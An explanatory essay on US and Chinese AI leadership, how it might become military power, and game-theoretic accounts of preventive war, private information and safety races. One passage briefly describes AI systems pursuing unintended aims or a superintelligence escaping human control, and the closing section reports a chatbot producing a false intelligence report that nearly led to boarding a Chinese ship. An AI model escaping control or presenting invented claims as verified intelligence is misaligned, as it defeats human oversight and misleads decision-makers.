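# Global and regional AI leadership and the risk of war over technological superiority

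## What AI leadership is and how it becomes military power

Governments compete to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) partly because they expect the leader to gain military power. Scholars and officials disagree about whether this competition makes war more or less likely, and about whether it matters if one state leads the world or several each lead a region. The main competitors are the United States and China, whose companies are far ahead of everyone else's, but the competition also involves states that make chips, host data centres or buy the finished technology. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in *Foreign Affairs*, observes that none of the governments and companies in the race has a clear idea of what winning would look like. This is partly because "leading in AI" can mean owning the best model, owning most of the chips, or having an army that fights better because of AI, and a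 state can have any one of these without the others.

### Leadership, superiority and decisive advantage

AI leadership means having the most capable AI systems, or the greatest ability to build and use them, compared with other states. AI superiority is a narrower term for a military advantage from AI that a state can use against a particular opponent. The advantage depends on the opponent. For example, software that picks out tanks in drone video helps against an armoured column but hardly at all against guerrillas in a city. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes such a lead as taking international relations from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy.

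A country can lead the world in a technology and gain a real military advantage from it, yet still be unable to dictate to a rival. The United States was in this position when it was the only nuclear power, a monopoly that began in 1945 and, as Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out, lasted just four years. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, during that monopoly. AI looks similar so far. Every model at the frontier of capability since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the research group Epoch AI, but this has not let Washington dictate to Beijing.

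Those who think AI could break the pattern usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and later superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. As Rendall and colleagues describe the argument, AI systems already help engineers build their successors, and better systems help more. If this loop runs fast enough, a state with a small early lead could end up too far ahead to catch. Asia Society disputes two assumptions in this argument. It says there is no finish line, because AGI would be a changing collection of systems that competitors can and will copy, and it doubts that denying a rival chips will preserve the gap. They disagree, then, about whether a leader's advantage would grow faster than rivals could erode it, which the size of today's lead can't settle, although it does set the starting point.

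### Models, compute and adoption in late 2026

In November 2026, two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly equal top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier on that index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a seven-month lag equals about eight points.

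The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), reached a similar figure by a different method. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined. The method, which comes from school examinations, gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that American models had reached DeepSeek's level about eight months earlier. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly twelve times DeepSeek's.

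Other estimates are much smaller. Asia Society puts the gap at two to three months, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 per cent in performance. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about two months behind. It scored 90 per cent against GPT-5.5's 96 on a well-known public science test, but 44 per cent against 78 on a software test that CAISI had built and kept private. Percentage gaps also shrink as both models approach full marks, even if the gap on harder problems stays wide. CAISI is part of the US government, so its findings call for some caution, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results. Seven or eight months seems the better-supported figure, and the gap may be widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed,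 2026) puts it at up to nine months, partly because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

The failure of any one Chinese AI company would do little damage to China's position, a strength that a comparison of best models hides. Gul (2026) stresses in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three companies at the frontier, while China has a changing group of dozens of strong ones.

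The American lead is far larger in compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks chips through customs records and estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. A Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

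Smuggling makes these numbers less certain but does not overturn them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, perhaps a third of China's total compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the smuggled chips are about 4 per cent of that. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips from its ownership count, but it also judges them too few to close much of the gap between Chinese companies and the big American cloud firms.

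Two facts limit how much state power the United States gains from its lead in compute. One Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in American data centres, as Stanford HAI notes, so the lead depends on an island that China claims. The chips also belong to companies, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power and think democracies have a brief opportunity to pull ahead. If they are right, Washington's control over those five companies matters about as much as the number of chips the companies own.

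Adoption, the use of AI by armies and industries, is the hardest of the leads to measure. Neither China's adoption targets nor its AI firms' sales show whether it is ahead. Its "AI+" plan of 2025 calls for AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration of the economy by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The consultancy Rhodium Group, in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, calls these targets vague and hard to quantify. Sales suggest that China is behind, since its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But sales may understate Chinese use, because many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and a factory that runs one on its own machines may pay the developer nothing.

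### From a capable model to a fielded force

An AI model affects the battlefield only after a defence ministry has bought it, factories have built the machines that carry it, soldiers have learned to work with it and commanders have changed how they plan and fight. Rendall and colleagues report a similar argument from sceptics, that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they can be put into practice.

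Procurement often fails because of delays. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes the Pentagon's attempt to reduce them. Under the plan, compliance reviews can no longer veto fielding timelines, and a handful of demonstration projects are meant to spread AI across services and agencies that no single office controls. China has no single programme of this kind and relies on state-directed special projects, competitions and purchasing under "military-civil fusion", its policy of turning civilian technology to military use. The American plan could still produce impressive demonstrations and little else. The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* reports that, according to defence analysts, Washington's efforts to regulate military AI purchases fall well short of the enforceable rules the armed forces need.

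At the production stage, China's advantage in manufacturing limits the American advantage in software, because even a drone with excellent software needs motors and batteries. China controls much of the world's supply of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, and Rhodium Group argues that Beijing could use this control to restrict American deployment of AI in robots and vehicles. The United States can make up part of the shortfall through allies such as Japan and Australia, so here too it shares its lead with allies.

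Training and doctrine are harder to observe. According to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from the Georgetown University centre CSET, Chinese military writings divide modernisation into three overlapping phases: mechanisation, the use of information technology, and "intelligentisation", the move to AI. CSET's later essay *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) draws on thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024, and describes a rapid push towards AI. Such requests show what an army wants to buy, but there is little public evidence for either country on whether the products work or whether units train with them.

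Even a military that already uses AI may gain less from it than its leaders hope. An essay in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that political and military realities limit how much AI can produce both smarter and faster decisions. For example, a staff that receives a target in seconds may still have to wait an hour for a minister's approval, or may have no missiles left to fire.

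A little arithmetic shows how these delays can cancel a lead in models. Suppose the leader's models are L months ahead, the leader takes *a* months to field a new model and the follower takes *b*. The leader's advantage in the field is then

L − (a − b).

If the leader is eight months ahead but takes 24 months to field its AI, while the follower takes 12, the result is minus four months, meaning the follower's troops have the better AI. If both armies are equally slow, the leader keeps its full eight-month lead. These fielding times are invented for illustration, and nobody has published reliable ones. Still, the formula shows that a lead of this size is small compared with the differences that slow or fast procurement could create.

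Cyber operations are the exception, because they need no factory and few new troops. A state can use a new model against an enemy's networks soon after its release, so *a* and *b* are both small and the lead in models counts almost in full. The findings favour the United States. The British and American testing institutes found Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, significantly below the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the best open-weight model in October, the Chinese GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. Any government can download such a model, so that gap also limits the United States' lead over small states with the skill and the chips to run one.

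### Stokes's five mechanisms

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supposes that AGI exists or is imminent and examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power from it. He argues that AGI would not lead to dominance by itself. A state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks and do them more cheaply than the alternatives. He allows that turning AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable. Within those limits, he names five mechanisms for doing so.

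One way AI leadership could become military power is through the economy. AGI could raise growth and productive capacity, and a richer state can pay for a larger force. Hardware can limit this effect, because a country can't use AGI to run its factories if the AGI needs more chips than the country has. A dynamic model from the research organisation RAND includes this limit. It tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, deployment and hardware separately, and compares cases in which scarce hardware limits deployment more or less strongly.

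AGI could also consolidate one state's influence over the global information environment, the news, search results and answers from which people form their views. That depends on other countries accepting the leader's systems. Stokes advises Washington to offer these countries alternatives that let them make their own choices, and Rhodium Group thinks it is a mistake to assume governments will readily trade sovereignty for access.

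The third mechanism, new military capabilities, is what most people have in mind when they speak of an AI race. It depends on every step from procurement to doctrine, and opponents also react. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures would defeat attempts to neutralise a rival's nuclear forces, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains differing views on whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance at all or mainly put destructive power into more hands.

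In large-scale misalignment or loss of control, AI systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend, so having AGI could cause a state to lose power. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence that escaped human control might end up at the top of the hierarchy, in which case neither the United States nor China would have won.

The last of Stokes's five mechanisms is downstream political effects. AGI could disrupt a society badly enough to weaken the state that built it, and he recommends programmes to limit the harm and preserve cohesion at home and abroad. This mechanism is perhaps the least predictable because it depends on how voters and ruling parties respond.

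The mechanisms can pull against each other. A government that rushes AGI into service for the sake of growth and weapons raises its own risk of losing control and of upheaval at home. The balance would also shift over time, and Stokes distinguishes a period when both states are pursuing AGI, one when a single state is on the cusp, one when a single state has it, and one when both do. He adds that the periods may blur if nobody can observe the moment of arrival. (Among his recommendations is an exercise to test when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.)

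### Ding's case for diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that technologies such as electricity and the computer change the balance of power by spreading through the whole economy. This takes decades, he argues, because firms have to reorganise and many ordinary engineers have to learn new skills. In his view, the state that spreads a technology most widely gains more than the state that invents it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry of the day, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories and became the leading economic power. Japan led in important branches of electronics in the 1980s, but computing spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United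 States.

On this view, a seven-month lead in models hardly matters. The writer Sebastian Mallaby similarly suggests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026) that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. Ding's theory does not imply that China will win, despite the country's AI+ targets and cheap open-weight models, because he has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them.

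Ding's argument faces two serious objections. First, the historical technologies he studied, such as the dynamo, did not help design their successors, whereas AI now does part of the work of AI research. If that loop accelerates, the inventor could pull away before diffusion has had time to matter. RAND's model allows for both effects, since better technology makes deployment easier, lessons from deployment improve the technology, and the income pays for more hardware. Second, Ding explains which states rise over a generation, but a war next year would depend on the forces already in service. In that war, a narrow lead in one capability, such as cyber attack, might matter more than the condition of the whole economy. His argument is therefore more useful for judging who will lead in 2050 than who could win a war in 2027.

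### Global and regional leaders

A state has global AI leadership if it leads all other states, and regional AI leadership if it leads the other states in its region. It has regional AI superiority if it has AI superiority over those neighbours, even if it does not lead globally. Whether one global leader or several regional ones would be more warlike is a separate question. These definitions can be tested against four cases.

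The United States leads the world in AI models and compute. Its lead in adoption is unproven, and it has no decisive strategic advantage. Whether it has AI superiority depends on the opponent. It almost certainly has it over a small state with weak computer networks, but its superiority over China is much less clear in a long war that used up hundreds of thousands of drones.

China leads its Asian neighbours in AI models by a wide margin, which makes it a regional leader. It also looks superior when compared only with the states of the region, but it may not be when the comparison includes American forces, which are based in Japan and South Korea and would probably fight alongside them. The broader comparison is the one that matters to a government deciding whether to fight, so a claim of regional superiority should count the help an opponent can expect from outside.

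Israel is the clearest example of a state that could have regional superiority without global leadership. It has produced no frontier models, but its army has used AI in war on a large scale. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that the army had used a system named Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, though the army disputed parts of that account. It is hard to say how much of Israel's military advantage comes from AI and how much from its aircraft and intelligence services. The advantage also depends partly on foreign suppliers. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians.

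A Gulf state such as the United Arab Emirates, which hosts American data centres, has a great deal of compute on its soil but much less say over it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between where a firm has its headquarters and where it produces. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link establishes government control. The Emirati government could seize a data centre or cut off its electricity, which gives it some bargaining power, but the American owner could withhold the models and the next generation of chips. Hosting also brings danger. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly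 become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain.

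## How shifting power and mistaken estimates lead to war

A state that gains AI superiority over a rival could use it to fight or to bargain for a better deal. War kills people and destroys property, so both governments would be better off if they agreed beforehand to whatever settlement the war would end in. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked how war could still break out between governments that weigh its harms properly. He left aside leaders who misjudge war through bias and leaders who enjoy its gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he thought this second group very important in practice.

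No authority stands above states to stop them from fighting, and a government may expect to gain more from a war than it loses. Fearon argues that these common explanations show why a government might consider war, but not why it can't get the same gains with smaller losses by negotiating.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1, such as a territory or control of a sea route. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*. The war also inflicts losses of *a* on A and *b* on B, both as fractions of the prize's value.

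A expects p − a from war, so it will accept any peaceful share x that is at least as large. B expects 1 − p − b from war. Under a settlement B keeps 1 − x, which is better than war as long as x is no more than p + b. Both states therefore prefer peace to war for any split in the range

p − a ≤ x ≤ p + b.

This bargaining range is a + b wide, so it exists whenever war costs either side anything. If p is 0.6 and each side's costs are 0.1, any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 per cent is better for both than fighting.

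AI superiority shifts this range but does not eliminate it. If better AI raises A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8, the range becomes 70 to 90 per cent, and A will demand more. B still does better by conceding than by fighting a war it would probably lose. On this model, a lead in AI, however large, changes the terms of peace but does not cause war if it is stable and known to both sides. The danger comes when the lead is changing or the two sides disagree about its size.

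One objection is that some prizes can't be divided. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, think it makes little sense to treat a race for a technology such as advanced AI as bargaining over shares, because the winner may gain so much power so suddenly. Fearon thought indivisible issues were a possible but unconvincing cause of war, since states can usually offer compensation on other issues. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even when a prize is indivisible, there are bargains both states would prefer to war. They could draw lots, with odds that match their chances in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But they have no way to make the loser of the draw accept the result. If AI is a winner-takes-all prize, the difficulty is therefore enforcing a bargain, which can also be difficult when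 the prize is easy to divide.

### Why a declining state might attack now

A commitment problem occurs when two sides fail to agree because one can't bind itself to keep the bargain once it is stronger. A rising state wants to avoid being attacked while it is still weak, so it has every reason to offer its rival generous terms, both now and in the future. But the rival knows it won't be able to enforce the promises about the future. Fearon concluded that this inability to make binding promises, and not the growth of a rival's power in itself, causes preventive war, which a state starts now to avoid fighting or yielding later from a weaker position. Powell added that the shift in power has to be large and rapid.

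A small model shows why speed matters. Suppose the prize yields 1 each year. The declining state would win a war with probability q1 this year and q2 in every later year. A war would reduce its payoff by c every year from then on, through ruined cities and lost trade. The state values each year at d times the year before.

If it fights now, it can expect q1 − c a year on average. If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the rising state has to offer only enough to prevent a war, which is q2 − c, or nothing if that number is negative. In the yearly average, this year has a weight of 1 − d and all later years together have a weight of d. The declining state therefore fights if

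q1 − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, q2 − c).

The results below assume that d is 0.9 and that the declining state has an even chance of winning now (q1 = 0.5).

| War cost c | Later chance q2 | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.415 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 | War |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Peace |

At the lower cost of war, the rising state can keep the peace only if the declining state's later chance of winning is at least about 0.43. If that chance will fall to 0.45, the rising state must give up 85 per cent of this year's prize to prevent war, but if it will fall to 0.40, the rising state would have to give up 130 per cent, which is more than the whole prize.

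The same decline does not cause war if it takes twice as long. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.45 after one year and to 0.40 after two. The rising state can then keep the peace by giving it 85 per cent of the prize in the first year and 80 per cent in the second, after which the declining state will accept 30 per cent. These are huge concessions for a rising state, but it can make them.

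When war costs 0.4 of the prize, no decline in power is large enough to cause war. Fighting now is worth 0.10 to the declining state, the same as this year's whole prize. The state therefore loses nothing by taking that prize instead of fighting, even if it expects to get nothing afterwards. Nuclear weapons can raise the cost of war far beyond this level.

Some German generals reasoned like the declining state before 1914. Russia planned to finish rebuilding its army and railways by about 1917, and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, argued for fighting before then. Historians still dispute how much this influenced the decision to go to war. In a later model, summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe consider a strong state that watches a weaker one build a new weapon. They found that the estimated time until the weapon is ready predicts preventive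 war better than the programme's existence does. If AI is similar, an intelligence report that a rival is six months from a breakthrough is more dangerous than knowing only that the rival is working towards one.

### Which assumptions AI strains

The model assumes that the rising state makes the offers, so in later years the declining state gets no more than it would get from a war. This assumption fits AI fairly well, though a state that fell behind in AI might still control something the leader needed, such as magnets or memory chips, and could then hold out for better terms.

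AI makes it harder to defend the assumption that the rising state can concede at most one period's worth of the prize in each period. The result depends heavily on the length of a period. If a period is a month instead of a year, with the same annual discount rate, a sudden and lasting fall of little more than half a percentage point in the declining state's chance of winning is enough to cause war, because the rising state can offer only a month's worth of the prize before power shifts. States often accept small, sudden shifts in power without fighting, partly because many concessions, such as territory, last much longer than a month. A leader in AI could also share chips or models, which would slow the shift in power.

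Sharing chips can backfire, though, since a concession may strengthen the side that receives it. Powell gives the examples of Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967, where whoever held the territory would be stronger in the next dispute. Advanced chips also strengthen whoever holds them, so a government that shares them to keep the peace may face larger demands a few years later.

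The assumption that a war settles the matter permanently looks weakest for a war over AI. Bombing can destroy data centres, but the engineers' knowledge survives, as do any copies of models that others have already downloaded. If victory only delays the rival by a few years, fighting now is worth less than q1 − c, and preventive war becomes less attractive. The prospect of a decisive strategic advantage would make preventive war more attractive, because a state that expected its rival to gain one would have to treat q2 as close to zero, with no chance of recovery. A government could therefore have to choose between a war that only delays its rival and a peace that might end in its own permanent defeat.

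The model also assumes that both sides know q1 and q2, but in practice officials have to guess them. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House volume, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. False beliefs can make war less likely as well as more likely. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war over it. They think the risk would be much higher if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly.

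### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preemptive attack is an attack on an enemy who is expected to attack within days or hours. Preventive war responds to a more distant fear, such as Moltke's that Russia would be stronger in 1917. The two terms are often confused. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes in the Perry World House volume of a "preemptive war" to stop a rival from acquiring dangerous AI, which would be preventive by these definitions.

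States are tempted to preempt when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose striking first adds f to a state's chance of winning. Each state compares peace with a war it starts itself, so A will keep the peace only if its share is at least p + f − a, and B only if A's share is at most p − f + b. A split that satisfies both exists only if 2f is no larger than a + b. If war costs each side 0.1, peace can survive a first-strike advantage of 0.1 but not one of 0.15.

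Powell points out that even in the second case there are settlements that both states would prefer to war, but neither can trust the other not to launch a surprise attack after signing one. He sees this as another sudden shift in power, since a state that waits may be struck first and left much weaker.

AI could increase f through cyber operations. An attack that disables an enemy's communications works best before the enemy has repaired its networks, and if both sides hold such weapons, both have a reason to strike quickly. Rendall and colleagues add that fears of a disarming strike, even if unjustified, could make governments quick to use force in a crisis.

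Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state may attack a rival if it expects that deterring it year after year would cost more in total than one attempt to remove the threat. A costly AI race that neither side dares to leave could put governments in that position.

### Private information about AI

Even when power is stable, two states may disagree about how much of it each has. Suppose A believes that it would win with probability pA, while B puts A's chance at pB. A will then demand at least pA − a, B will offer at most pB + b, and no settlement will look acceptable to both if

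pA − pB > a + b.

With costs of 0.1 each, this happens if A puts its chance of winning at 0.70 and B puts A's chance at 0.45. A will then insist on at least 60 per cent, and B will concede no more than 55 per cent.

Fearon argued that two rational governments with the same evidence would reach the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, at least one must have private information about its own forces or resolve. They could in principle settle the disagreement by sharing what they know. But each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength, or sometimes to hide it, so neither can simply believe what the other says.

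A government may also knowingly risk war. Suppose B has heard that A has a new AI system for planning attacks. If the system works, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and if it does not, with probability 0.4. War again costs each side 0.1. B can guarantee peace by offering A 50 per cent, or it can offer 30 per cent, which A will accept only if the system does not work. If B thinks there is a one in four chance that the system works, the low offer gives B an average of 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is better than the 0.5 it would keep by offering 50 per cent. So B makes the low offer and accepts a 25 per cent risk of war. It would make the higher offer only if it thought the system more likely than not to work.

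A could avoid this war by proving that its system works, but with AI that is unusually hard to do without giving away some of the advantage. If a state demonstrates that it can break into a network, the other side learns which flaw to repair, and outsiders who are given access to a model may train their own on its answers. States may prefer secrecy anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states hide their military capabilities to get better bargains, even though this raises the risk of war.

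Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that the tests meant to measure them are imprecise and often wrong. A state might also enter a confrontation unaware that the other side had already broken into its systems, so both would expect to win. CAISI and China Daily have already given very different estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. Those estimates don't predict who would win a war, but generals who start from such different figures could easily disagree about that too.

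Better information would not prevent every war, however. Powell's example is Britain in 1939. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the British government became more certain of his aims and more certain that it could not accept them. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's aims in the east that "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Powell also notes that civil wars often continue for years after both sides have learned exactly how strong the other is. Similarly, accurate intelligence about a rival's AI could reassure a government that had overestimated the threat, or confirm to a government that its state would decline.

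The theory is also better at identifying dangerous conditions than at predicting particular wars. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly decides which crises end in fighting. He compares explaining a single war to explaining why a coin landed heads. If he is right, analysts can say at most whether AI makes such crises more frequent or more dangerous, and years of peace during an AI race would be only weak evidence that the race was safe.

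### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Brundage and the political scientist Sarah Kreps disagree in the Perry World House volume about whether fast progress towards AGI would make war more likely. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. A government that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is for defence or attack assumes the worst and builds up its own. Kreps points to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's strength and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

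Faster development would shorten this ambiguous period, as long as rivals could follow each other's progress. Kreps suggests they could do this by tracking published test results and the size and energy use of computing clusters. She also thinks AGI could help prevent crises once it exists. For instance, it could simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions and show leaders how an adversary was likely to interpret them. If rival governments used similar simulations, their expectations might converge.

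Much of this case depends on openness, which a race gives states reasons to avoid. Kreps acknowledges the problem, comparing it to a prisoner's dilemma in which a state that discloses its progress loses out to one that does not. Her timing also looks doubtful. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, but Rendall and colleagues observe that many people now expect it within a decade, which would make the ambiguous period short even without a race. And if Asia Society is right that AGI has no finish line, the ambiguity will continue after AGI arrives, with governments still guessing about each other's systems years later.

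Brundage thinks the pace is itself the danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He argues that companies competing at this speed take less care. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do so. Companies once held back some finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test them.

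He describes two ways this haste could lead to war. The first is a "flash war", named after the 2010 stock market flash crash, in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other too quickly for people to stop the escalation. The second is a preventive war by a state that believes its rival will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear deterrent or launch cyber attacks it can't stop. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to communicate. Even so, they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown why they needed one.

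Kreps and Brundage are partly describing different causes of war. Her argument concerns private information, and a shorter period of ambiguity does leave fewer occasions for bad guesses. His argument about preventive war concerns the commitment problem, and the worked example supports it, because a fall from 0.5 to 0.40 is survivable over two years but not over one. Fast, secret progress would combine both dangers. Slow, visible progress would largely satisfy both of them, since Kreps objects mainly to the ambiguity and Brundage to the haste. But it would also require rivals to trust each other's restraint, which is difficult for the same reason that trusting each other's other promises is.

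### Does it help to know a rival's progress?

Historical studies of arms races do not settle whether races cause wars. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, early research by Lewis Fry Richardson and Michael Wallace found that rapid arming and war tended to go together. Michael Horn later found that brief bursts of arming did not raise the risk of war, and Susan Sample found that most arms races were associated with more conflict, but not those involving nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals. These studies mostly concern states accumulating more of the same weapons, so they are an uncertain guide to a race for a new technology.

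Emery-Xu and colleagues instead built a formal model of such a race. Two states compete to build a powerful but dangerous technology. State i starts with a capability xᵢ and chooses a level of safety sᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so its performance in the race is kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ. Its chance of beating state j is

σ(m(kᵢ − kⱼ)),

where σ is the same function that CAISI used to compare models and m measures how decisive a small lead is. If m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning. If m is 50, the same lead gives a 99 per cent chance.

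The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability sᵢ and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone. If the technology works, the winner gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − η, where η (eta) is enmity, meaning how much a state minds the other's victory. If there is a disaster, both states get 0.

If both states know they are equally capable, the model implies that each chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), capped at 1. With m at 4 and the highest enmity (η = 1), both choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. Each would prefer that both took more care, but a state that took more care alone would be more likely to lose. If enmity falls by half, both choose full safety and there is no risk of disaster.

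The model compares cases in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or both their own and their rival's. Learning a rival's capability can reduce the risk, because a state that finds it is far behind competes less hard, and a leader that knows it is far ahead can be more careful. It can also increase the risk if the two states learn that they are nearly level, since both then cut back on safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer on average than private knowledge, except when the race is highly decisive. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion about information from an earlier model, but that model assumed that the state with the best performance always wins.

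It is hard to say how much a small lead in AI matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter most when a technology is a new version of an existing one and the way forward is clear. Much recent progress in AI fits that description, since it has come from training similar systems with more computing power. This is a reason not to rely on openness alone. But if rivals can quickly copy the leader's advances, a small lead will matter little and openness should help. The disasters in their model are accidents with the technology, so its results apply to war only where an accident could start one, as when a warning system falsely reports an attack.

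False beliefs about a rival can also start a race. The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein said after the war that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Better intelligence might have slowed that race, though probably only until the next rival appeared.

How a state acts when it knows it is behind depends on how far behind it is and how much it fears losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which both sides gain knowledge over time and can either wait to make a technology safer or use it at once. A state that is very far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits unless it catches up. A highly hostile state that is only somewhat behind uses the technology at once despite the risk, because that is its only chance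 of winning. If that state catches up, the shared risk falls. The model suggests that a gap of seven or eight months between American and Chinese AI could be more dangerous than either a tie or a gap of several years, but only if each government sees the other's victory as a catastrophe.

### The false report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report written with help from an AI chatbot circulated in the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

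*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the error happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI to help put this answer into the military's standard report format, which apparently made the mistake look like verified intelligence. The military sent up aircraft, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Officials called off the operation after they examined the evidence more closely and found the error.

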